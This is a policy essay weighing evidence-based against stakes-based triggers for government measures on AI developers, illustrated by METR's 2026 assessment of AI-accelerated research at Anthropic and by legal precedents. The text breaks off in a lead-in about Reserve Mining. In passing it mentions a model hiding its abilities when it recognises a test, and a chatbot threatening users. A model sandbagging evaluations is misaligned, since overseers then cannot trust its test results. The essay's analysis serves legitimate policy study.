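# Should restrictions on AI developers scale with the strength of the evidence or with the size of the possible harm?

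## The two rules and the ladder of measures they govern

Regulators of dangerous industries usually have a range of powers, from demanding records to closing a plant, and legislators have to decide when a regulator may move from a mild power to a harsh one. Governments that want powers over the companies building the most capable AI systems face the same decision, and there are two competing designs. An evidence-based design ties each measure to how sure the government is that a danger exists, so harsher measures need more proof. A stakes-based design ties each measure to expected harm, the probability of the danger multiplied by the damage it would do, so a government may act harshly on weak evidence if the possible damage is large enough.

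A case from November 2026 illustrates the choice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent about eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It concluded, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI helping to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check this conclusion.

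Suppose a government with legal powers over Anthropic has to respond to the worry that better models will speed up the research that produces still better models, until their abilities outgrow the tests and safeguards people have built for them. The extreme case is what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote there that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The speed-up could also turn out to be modest or fizzle out, and the government has to choose a measure before it knows which will happen.

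### Five rungs

Its options form a ladder, an ordered set of measures from mild to harsh. Each measure is a rung.

| Rung | Measure | Cost to the developer | How far a government can undo it | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | Nothing to undo | Nobody |
| 1 | Reporting and inspection | Staff time, some risk to trade secrets | Almost fully, unless secrets leak | The developer |
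| 2 | Required safeguards or limits on release | Engineering work, late or lost sales | Mostly, by lifting the order | The developer, and customers who lose a model or a feature |
| 3 | Pause of named training runs | Idle computing power, ground lost to rivals | The run can resume, but the lost months stay lost | The developer now, users of the next model later |
| 4 | Shutdown | The business | Barely, once staff and customers have gone | Everyone who relies on the company's models |

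Intrusiveness means how much a measure burdens the developer and its users, who did nothing wrong, and how hard the measure is to undo. Reversibility probably matters as much as money. A regulator can lift a release limit in an afternoon, but a company that has closed does not get its staff back if a court later finds the order mistaken. Rung 3 covers only *named* training runs to limit its reach. A pause on two listed runs lets the rest of the laboratory keep working, whereas a pause on all large training runs comes close to a shutdown for a company that depends on its next model.

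The order of the rungs is a rule of thumb. Pulling a widely used model from sale is a harsh version of rung 2, and it can hurt more people than pausing one training run that the public doesn't know about.

Rung 1 also produces evidence, which the harsher rungs mostly do not. As an indication of scale, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort for METR's visit at about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. But METR came by invitation, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. Inspectors with statutory authority could give the unredacted material to the officials who decide on the higher rungs.

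### Rule E and rule S

Each design reduces to one line.

- **Rule E** (evidence) allows rung k if p ≥ t(k).
- **Rule S** (stakes) allows rung k if p × L ≥ h(k).

Each rung has a number k, from 0 to 4. The probability p is the chance, given the available evidence, that the danger is real, and the stakes L are the size of the harm if it is, in a fixed unit such as lives or dollars. The evidence threshold t(k) is the lowest p at which a government may use rung k, and the expected-harm threshold h(k) is the lowest p × L at which it may do so. Both thresholds rise with k, and both are zero for rung 0, since a government needs no justification for doing nothing. Lawyers usually express t(k) as a verbal standard of proof, such as reasonable suspicion or clear and convincing evidence.

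The rules permit measures but do not require them. If a rule allows rung 3, it also allows rungs 1 and 2, and officials may stop at any of them. Neither formula includes the cost of the measure or the share of the harm it would prevent, so whoever sets the thresholds has to account for both in deciding how high to set them.

On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical, the boundary of rule E for a given rung is a vertical line at t(k), because the rule ignores L. The boundary of rule S is a curve that slopes down to the right, because a larger L makes up for a smaller p. The rules therefore disagree in two corners of the graph. Only rule S allows the measure when the danger is improbable but enormous, and only rule E allows it, even if it is a shutdown, when the danger is nearly certain but small. Most of the argument about AI concerns the first corner, but it is also a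 defect in rule E that it lets a government close a company over a proven but trivial harm.

### Probability and weight

"Strength of evidence" can mean how probable the evidence makes the danger, or how much good evidence that probability rests on, which is its weight. Rule E has a reputation for respecting evidence, but it uses only the probability, p, so it makes no distinction between a 5% estimate based on many tests and a 5% guess.

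A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose tests can provoke a dangerous failure. One laboratory has run a hundred tests and seen five failures, so it estimates the risk at 5%. Another has run no tests. Its staff also estimate 5%, but this is a guess that they trust about as much as ten tests, so it counts as half a failure in ten. Each laboratory then runs one more test and sees a failure. The first laboratory's estimate rises to 6 in 101, or 5.9%, and the second's rises to 1.5 in 11, or 13.6%. If t(3) were 10%, that one failure would make a pause possible at the second laboratory but not at the first.

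Low weight means that further investigation is likely to raise or lower the estimate of a danger, not that the danger is smaller. This favours measures that gather information and counts against measures a government cannot reverse. Neither Rule E nor Rule S, as stated, takes this into account.

There are no past failures to count for a runaway loop in AI research, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harms. That seems right, but people will interpret much of this evidence differently.

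### What anyone knows about AI that speeds up AI research

The value of p depends on how the event is defined. In a 2026 research note for METR, its researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI models help produce better AI models, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Under the loosest definition p is already close to 1, while under the strictest its value is unknown.

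The pace of progress is the best-measured part. METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny notes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and made a heavily hedged guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Part of the acceleration has at least one rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found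 in April that three of four capability metrics showed acceleration, and credited reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Human researchers can invent a better type of model without AI speeding up its own development.

Anthropic's own numbers are harder to use. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's most quoted figure, which is for August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure also doesn't measure speed, since the tasks Claude leads could be the easy ones. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them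 and one person's productivity gain doesn't equal the company's.

Anthropic has also given different accounts of whether the pace had doubled. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two overall. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, which leaves open whether the pace had doubled. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic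 acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is milder about the July models, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So people with access to private data could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

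None of this settles whether the loop can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI capabilities would keep accelerating without outside growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale. The third is how much a one-unit gain in capabilities raises research productivity, which must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports, they estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, about six-tenths of the required level. The figure has been rising, but they describe the uncertainty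 as vast, partly because AI companies publish almost nothing on how much computing power they spend running models for research. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Measuring the pace of progress will not resolve this either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. A measured doubling of the pace therefore makes a self-sustaining loop more likely, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. METR's team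 saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within twelve months, and said its view on this had changed during the assessment.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A government that chooses a rung on such evidence can go wrong in two ways. It can use a measure against a danger that is not real (a false alarm), or fail to use one against a danger that is (a missed danger). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same pair as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective interventions and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

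Rule E tends to miss real dangers. Suppose t(3) is 50% and ten separate dangers come up over the years, each with a probability of 40%. Rule E doesn't allow a pause in any of these cases, but if the estimates are sound, about four of the dangers are real. The problem gets worse when evidence arrives late or when the company under scrutiny holds it, as Anthropic does.

Rule S tends to produce false alarms when L is very large. If a government pauses training whenever the probability of a sufficiently terrible danger reaches 5%, and again its estimates are sound, as many as 19 pauses in 20 will be against dangers that did not exist. A defender of rule S would not consider this a flaw, because the twentieth pause may prevent enough harm to justify the other nineteen. That depends on the burden of a false alarm, which is small on rung 1 and enormous on rung 4.

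In the Anthropic case the two rules would probably agree near the bottom of the ladder. Most legislators would set t(1) low enough for a measured doubling, with AI as its likely cause, to justify an inspection. Rung 3 is harder because under rule E officials would have to defend a value of p for a loop that escapes control, and the published evidence cannot support a high value. Under rule S they could point to L instead, and the dispute would then be about who decides how large L is.

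## Tying each measure to a standard of proof

To apply rule E, officials need a value for t(k), the evidence threshold for each rung. Lawyers in Britain and the United States mostly work with five standards for how sure a decision-maker must be. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect something. Probable cause, mainly an American term, means reasonable grounds for believing it. The balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a good deal stronger, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature that wanted rule E could require reasonable suspicion for inspections, clear and convincing evidence for shutdowns, and something in between for rungs 2 and 3.

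### What judges take the standards to mean

This only works if the people who apply the phrases understand them in roughly the same way. In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked every federal judge in the United States, including retired ones, to turn nine legal standards into percentages, and 195 returned the survey. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) covers 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who answered similar questions at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

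| Standard | McCauliff, average | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, average | Standard deviation in the later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Balance of probabilities | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

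The averages rise in the expected order, but individual judges disagreed a lot. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation (how far answers typically fall from their average) was over 22 points, so one judge could have answered 20% and another 65% without either being unusual. In McCauliff's survey, the answers for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%, with 78 judges below 50%, 52 at exactly 50% and 36 above it. Twenty-one judges equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, which no prosecutor could reach.

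Judges agreed most about the standards that juries also use at the end of a trial. They agreed least about reasonable suspicion and probable cause, which judges apply alone at earlier stages. Copying this system for AI would tie the mildest measures to the standards judges agree on least, so one judge could allow an inspection on evidence that another would reject. McCauliff concluded that adding more standards confuses the people who apply them, which supports using few distinct thresholds.

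Writing percentages into the statute would remove the disagreement over words, but it would make decisions depend heavily on small differences in p. In 2004, for example, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority relied partly on an older survey of judges, and the dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a search for fool's gold. That witness was reporting on people she had seen, whereas an official who puts the chance of a runaway research loop at 55% rather than 45% has no comparable experience to draw on. Under a numerical statute, a training pause could depend on that difference.

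### Police stops and civil commitment

American police already work under a version of rule E. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer with reasonable suspicion has been able to stop a person briefly and pat them down for weapons. An arrest requires probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The measures that require less proof help supply evidence for the stricter ones. A weapon found during a stop can give the officer probable cause for an arrest, much as a laboratory inspection might produce the evidence for a release limit.

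The comparison is weaker for what officials have to prove. Police usually suspect someone of an act that has already happened or is under way, and acts leave traces, whereas the danger from an AI system may lie entirely in the future.

*Addington v. Texas* (1979) is closer, because it involved a prediction. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted he was ill but argued that there was no sound basis for calling him dangerous and that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought the balance of probabilities was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions and required clear and convincing evidence.

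The justices reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money the parties share that risk about equally, so the balance of probabilities is fair. A person whom a court wrongly commits loses far more than the state does, so the state has to prove more. But the justices did not require the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, for three reasons. Doctors and relatives keep seeing the patient and can get a mistaken commitment reversed. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated harms that person, whereas acquitting a guilty defendant does not harm the defendant. And psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness to that standard.

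The justices did not put numbers on this reasoning, but one can do so roughly. The break-even probability is the damage from a false alarm divided by the combined damage from a false alarm and a missed danger. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, 75% if a false alarm is three times as bad, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad. The last two figures are close to the surveyed judges' averages for clear and convincing evidence and for proof beyond reasonable doubt. An evidence threshold therefore already contains a judgement about stakes. The legislature makes that judgement once, for a typical case, and rule E stops officials from revising it when a case is far from typical.

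The Court's third reason is the most uncomfortable, since it makes poor evidence a reason to lower the government's standard of proof. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature. Legislatures would face the same choice for AI on rungs 3 and 4. Nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a future model will escape control, so a legislature that set that standard would in effect abolish the power. But the Court also justified the lower standard by the chance to correct mistakes later, which is much smaller after a shutdown than after a commitment.

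### How Britain's terrorism standard moved

Britain has repeatedly changed how much proof a minister needs before restricting a terrorism suspect. The restrictions are for people the authorities cannot prosecute or deport, often because the evidence is secret. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that detaining foreign suspects indefinitely without trial breached their human rights. Parliament replaced detention with control orders in 2005, and replaced those with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) in 2011.

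| Act | What the minister needed | Notable features | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 | Reasonable grounds for suspecting involvement in terrorism | Long curfews, forced relocation | 12 months, renewable without limit |
| TPIM Act 2011 | Reasonable belief | Overnight residence at a set address, limits on travel and contacts, no forced relocation | Two years |
| Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 | Satisfaction on the balance of probabilities | Relocation up to 200 miles from home | Two years |
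| Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021 | Reasonable belief | Relocation, with lie-detector and drug tests | Five years |

Under the UK's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, a minister could impose an ordinary control order on reasonable suspicion, but an order that deprived someone of liberty had to be made by a court on the balance of probabilities. No government ever asked for one of the stricter orders. Ministers instead made the ordinary ones as tough as they thought the law allowed, until the House of Lords ruled in 2007 that an 18-hour daily curfew was a deprivation of liberty. If limits on AI releases need less proof than a pause, officials may similarly be tempted to write release conditions that no company can meet.

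The standard changed for a different reason each time. In 2011 a new coalition government thought control orders too harsh, so it softened the measures and raised the standard from suspicion to belief. After two suspects absconded, Parliament brought relocation back in 2015 and raised the standard again, as David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had recommended. Rule E should work like the 2015 change, with a harsher measure needing more proof.

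In 2021 the changes went the other way. After attacks by convicted terrorists at Fishmongers' Hall in London in 2019 and in Streatham in 2020, the government asked Parliament to restore the reasonable suspicion standard and remove the time limit. Jonathan Hall, who by then held Anderson's former post as reviewer, doubted that the need for a lower standard had been shown. After opposition in the House of Lords, the government settled for reasonable belief and a five-year limit, which still allowed longer measures on weaker proof than before.

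People had come to think more was at stake, and Parliament responded by lowering the threshold for everyone. I would expect the same after a serious AI incident.

 

### Past facts and future harm

English family courts have had to decide whether more serious allegations need stronger proof. Several judges had suggested that they call for a "heightened" civil standard, but the House of Lords unanimously rejected this in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case in which the trial judge had been unable to decide whether a child had suffered abuse. The Lords held that the standard was the plain balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", in Baroness Hale's words, however serious the allegation or the consequences.

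The Lords had a separate explanation for why serious allegations can seem to need more proof. Some allege rare events, and a judge needs better evidence to be persuaded that a rare event happened. But grave events are not always improbable. If it is clear that one of two people assaulted a child, it makes no sense to start by assuming that neither is likely to have done it. People sometimes make the same mistake about AI, treating a catastrophic outcome as unlikely simply because it would be catastrophic.

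*In re B* supports rule E, but only for facts about the past. The UK Supreme Court set out the law on predictions in *Re S-B (Children)* (2009), a case about two brothers. The elder had bruises at four weeks old, which one of his parents had probably inflicted. Nobody had ever harmed the younger, and the case for removing him rested on what might happen to him. For a prediction like this, a court needs only a real possibility of harm that it cannot sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the harm, even if the harm is less likely than not. A court can therefore act on a smaller chance that a child will be killed than it would need if the risk were that the child would miss school.

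So English family courts use rule E for what has happened and something close to rule S for what may happen next. They also require predictions to rest on proven facts, not mere suspicion of past abuse. Under a similar approach to AI, officials might have to prove on the balance of probabilities that a model had broken out of a test environment. They could then act on a much smaller chance that its successor would break out in real-world use.

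### Moving the burden to the developer

In all these examples the government carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Suppose instead that a developer may release a model only after showing with 95% certainty that it is not dangerous. The restriction then applies even when the chance of danger is only slightly above 5%, which would fall far short of all five standards if the government had to prove its case.

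Putting the burden on the developer with a standard of s has the same effect as giving the government a threshold of 1 − s. Lowering the government's standard from 75% to 50% lowers the threshold by 25 points, while keeping the standard at 75% and moving the burden to the developer lowers it by 50 points, to 25%. With a 95% standard, moving the burden lowers the threshold to 5%. The burden hardly matters only when the standard is close to 50%, because there it decides little more than ties. A legislative debate that concentrates on the standard of proof can therefore miss the more important choice of who bears the burden.

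Without good tests, the government cannot prove danger and the developer cannot prove safety, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

There is a limit to what testing can prove, though. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure occurs in fewer than 5% of trials, a developer needs 59 trials in a row without one. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. For rarer dangers, the burden could amount to a ban unless the developer can make its case another way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list three kinds of argument a developer might use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt the harmful act.

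Two AI companies have already taken on a burden of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

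OpenAI made a similar statement about GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, before the model's release. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" capability level, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI named Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. A rule requiring a positive finding would have triggered restrictions up to 25 days later. The suspicion was right in this case, but one case is weak evidence of how often such triggers produce false alarms.

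Both companies responded with measures from the lower and middle rungs, which they could relax if the worry proved unfounded. "Cannot rule out" is much harder to defend as a trigger for shutting a company down, since there will always be something that nobody can rule out. The phrase also has no fixed threshold, so it could apply at a 5% chance of danger or at a 0.1% chance. A company could move from one to the other without changing the wording of its policy.

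These triggers are also weaker than they look because each company decides for itself whether it has met its burden of proof. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development. The scores involve judgement and cover only companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practice. Still, an outsider could not use most of these documents to establish that a company had failed to meet its own burden.

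### Why the evidence may come late, or never

The standards in this section developed mostly in settings where the state can gather its own evidence. Police can interview witnesses, and social workers can visit a home. But an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own models, as the redactions in METR's Anthropic assessment illustrate. Under rule E, the developer may be better off not producing more evidence.

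Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a test catches four out of five dangerous models and never flags a safe one, and the government may block a release only if the probability of danger is at least 50%. If the developer does not run the test, the probability stays at 20% and the model goes on sale. If it does, there is a 16% chance that the test will expose a danger and stop the sale, so a developer that cares only about the sale has no reason to run it.

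If the burden of proof is on the developer, with a standard of 95%, the model stays off the market without the test, because p is 20% and the limit is 5%. With the test, there is an 84% chance of a clean result, which would lower p to 4.8% and allow the sale. The developer now has a reason to run a good test, since one that caught only half of all dangerous models would leave p at 11% after a clean result, and the model would stay off the market.

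This depends on officials knowing how good the test is. Developers would have an incentive to overstate its quality, and even an honest estimate would be too high if the model hides its abilities when it recognises a test. Besides moving the burden of proof, a government can require specified tests and penalise developers that fail to report the results. In many countries, a judge may also assume that a document one side destroyed or withheld would have hurt that side's case. Giving an AI regulator the same power would give developers less reason to withhold evidence.

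Even a developer that tests honestly can get the proof too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Those launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, but they were weak evidence of safety. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. A regulator that waited for observed failures would have had nothing to act on until the tenth launch, although engineers already had reasons to worry.

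### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and colleagues were responding to a broader movement for "evidence-based AI policy". When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, saying that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from advanced models. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that policymakers should not act on estimates of the risk from human-level AI, because there were no past data to calibrate them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, made the case most carefully, calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly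 committal" policy.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but object that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from getting it. Researchers' knowledge of AI depends on what companies disclose and on which harms are easy to measure, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Anyone who waits for strong evidence from this research will systematically overlook some risks.

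They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Ingredient bans are substantive rules for food, and nutrition labels are process rules. They argue that uncertainty about AI is a reason for governments to pass process rules now, starting with those that help people identify and study the risks. They set out 15 goals for such rules and find that the United States, the European Union, China and four other countries could all do more.

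Casper and colleagues argue partly from history. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence, and used the delay to protect their business. Casper and colleagues add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. This complaint is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong. The historical cases are also a selected sample. People remember tobacco and climate change because the dangers were real, and they are less likely to remember scares that came to nothing while officials waited. We would have to count both to know how often waiting was a mistake.

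The other side's better reply is that its high standard applies only to highly committal policy, which leaves room for reporting duties and inspections on much weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues object that the seventeen authors recommended reporting and monitoring without giving regulators any definite role, and that their milestones for further research were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. They worry that others could use such calls for more research to delay regulation.

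The California expert report came out in June 2025 and involved several people from the seventeen-person article. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, was one of the report's two lead writers, and Fei-Fei Li, another of the seventeen, co-led the group. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended "evidence-generating policy" and described the tools in more detail. It said companies should have to publish information about their systems, with independent checks on what they claim. It also said governments should protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. The group chose not to copy medicine's standards of evidence, which often put randomised trials first, because the science of testing AI is too immature.

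The two camps therefore disagree little about rung 1. Both support measures that produce evidence, and they differ mainly on how far governments should make them compulsory. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the higher rungs. If nobody can estimate p, a government with the burden of proof can never meet t(3), and a developer with it can never prove itself safe. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it does not settle who should carry the burden.

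The hardest cases are on rung 2, because the distinction between process and substance is less clear there than for food labels. A compulsory safety test before release is a process rule, and a week-long test burdens the developer about as much as an inspection. But a year-long test amounts to a ban on the model, because companies in this industry replace their best models every few months.

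## Letting high stakes lower the proof required

Rule S also needs a number for each rung: h(k), the expected harm at which a government may use it. To find one, compare a single measure with doing nothing. If the danger is real, the measure prevents a share e of the harm L, where e is its effectiveness. Since the danger has only a probability p of being real, the measure prevents p × L × e on average, and it costs C either way. Acting pays if

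p × L × e > C,

so the lowest probability at which it pays, written p*, is

p* = C / (e × L).

Suppose that pausing a company's named training runs costs $20 billion and prevents 60% of the harm. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the pause saves $600 billion when the danger is real, so p*, the probability of danger at which the pause breaks even, is 20 ÷ 600, or about 3.3%. If the harm would be $100 trillion, p* is about 0.033%, or one chance in 3,000.

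| Harm if the danger is real | Probability needed to justify the pause |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | The pause never pays |
| $37 billion | 90% |
| $44 billion | 75% |
| $67 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 3.3% |
| $100 trillion | 0.033% |

On McCauliff's averages, all five courtroom standards correspond to harms between about $37 billion and $110 billion. For larger harms, rule S allows the pause on less evidence than a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. For a harm of $10 billion, the pause costs more than the harm it would prevent even if the danger is certain, so rule S, unlike rule E, doesn't let a government use a harsh measure against a trivial harm.

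The break-even probability behind *Addington* is another form of the same formula. A false alarm wastes C and a missed danger loses e × L − C, for a total of e × L. Under rule S, officials repeat this calculation for every case.

The formula assumes that a one-in-3,000 chance of losing $100 trillion is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $33 billion. It also compares the pause only with doing nothing, although a cheaper restriction might work nearly as well.

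### Learned Hand's barge

The best-known legal version of this comparison comes from a case about a sunken barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

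In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was liable if B was less than P × L. Dividing both sides by L gives P > B ÷ L, which equals p* when effectiveness is 100%, because Hand assumed the precautions would work.

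Hand put no numbers on any of the formula's three terms, and his ruling was narrow. He held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Dividing the loss from an accident is also very different from authorising a government to stop something that has not happened. In *Carroll Towing* everyone knew that the barge had sunk and roughly what it was worth. Hand took the formula much further in 1950, when he used it to uphold the convictions of Communist Party leaders, a ruling that the Supreme Court affirmed the next year in *Dennis v. United States*.

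### Lead in petrol

The idea entered public health regulation with leaded petrol. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, and the EPA estimated that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and scientists could not separate the effects of each source.

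The companies that made the additive argued that the EPA needed proof of actual, or at least probable, harm. Two of the three judges who first heard the case took a similar view, reasoning that the only convincing evidence of future harm was past harm. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented the first time, wrote for the majority that danger has no fixed probability and that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation was "inversely proportional" to the harm. That is the relation between p* and L, leaving out cost and effectiveness.

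Wright also explained why section 108 of the same Act worked differently. It required the EPA to find that a pollutant was already doing harm before listing it for national air quality standards. He thought this reasonable because a listing forced every state to meet the new standards on a fixed timetable, with health taking priority over cost. So Congress had used something like rule S for the contents of petrol and something like rule E for the more disruptive power to list pollutants.

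Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the EPA had not even shown that small children more likely than not swallowed lead dust from traffic. Later events supported the majority. In 1977 Congress rewrote the Act to let the EPA act against pollution it could reasonably expect to endanger health. A national health survey found that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

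### Asbestos in Lake Superior

A year before the final *Ethyl* ruling, a federal appeals court in the Midwest faced a case with weaker evidence and a harsher measure. Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The federal government sued over water pollution in 1972. The lawsuit became a health case in June 1973 because experts could not meaningfully distinguish fibres in the waste from a type of asbestos.

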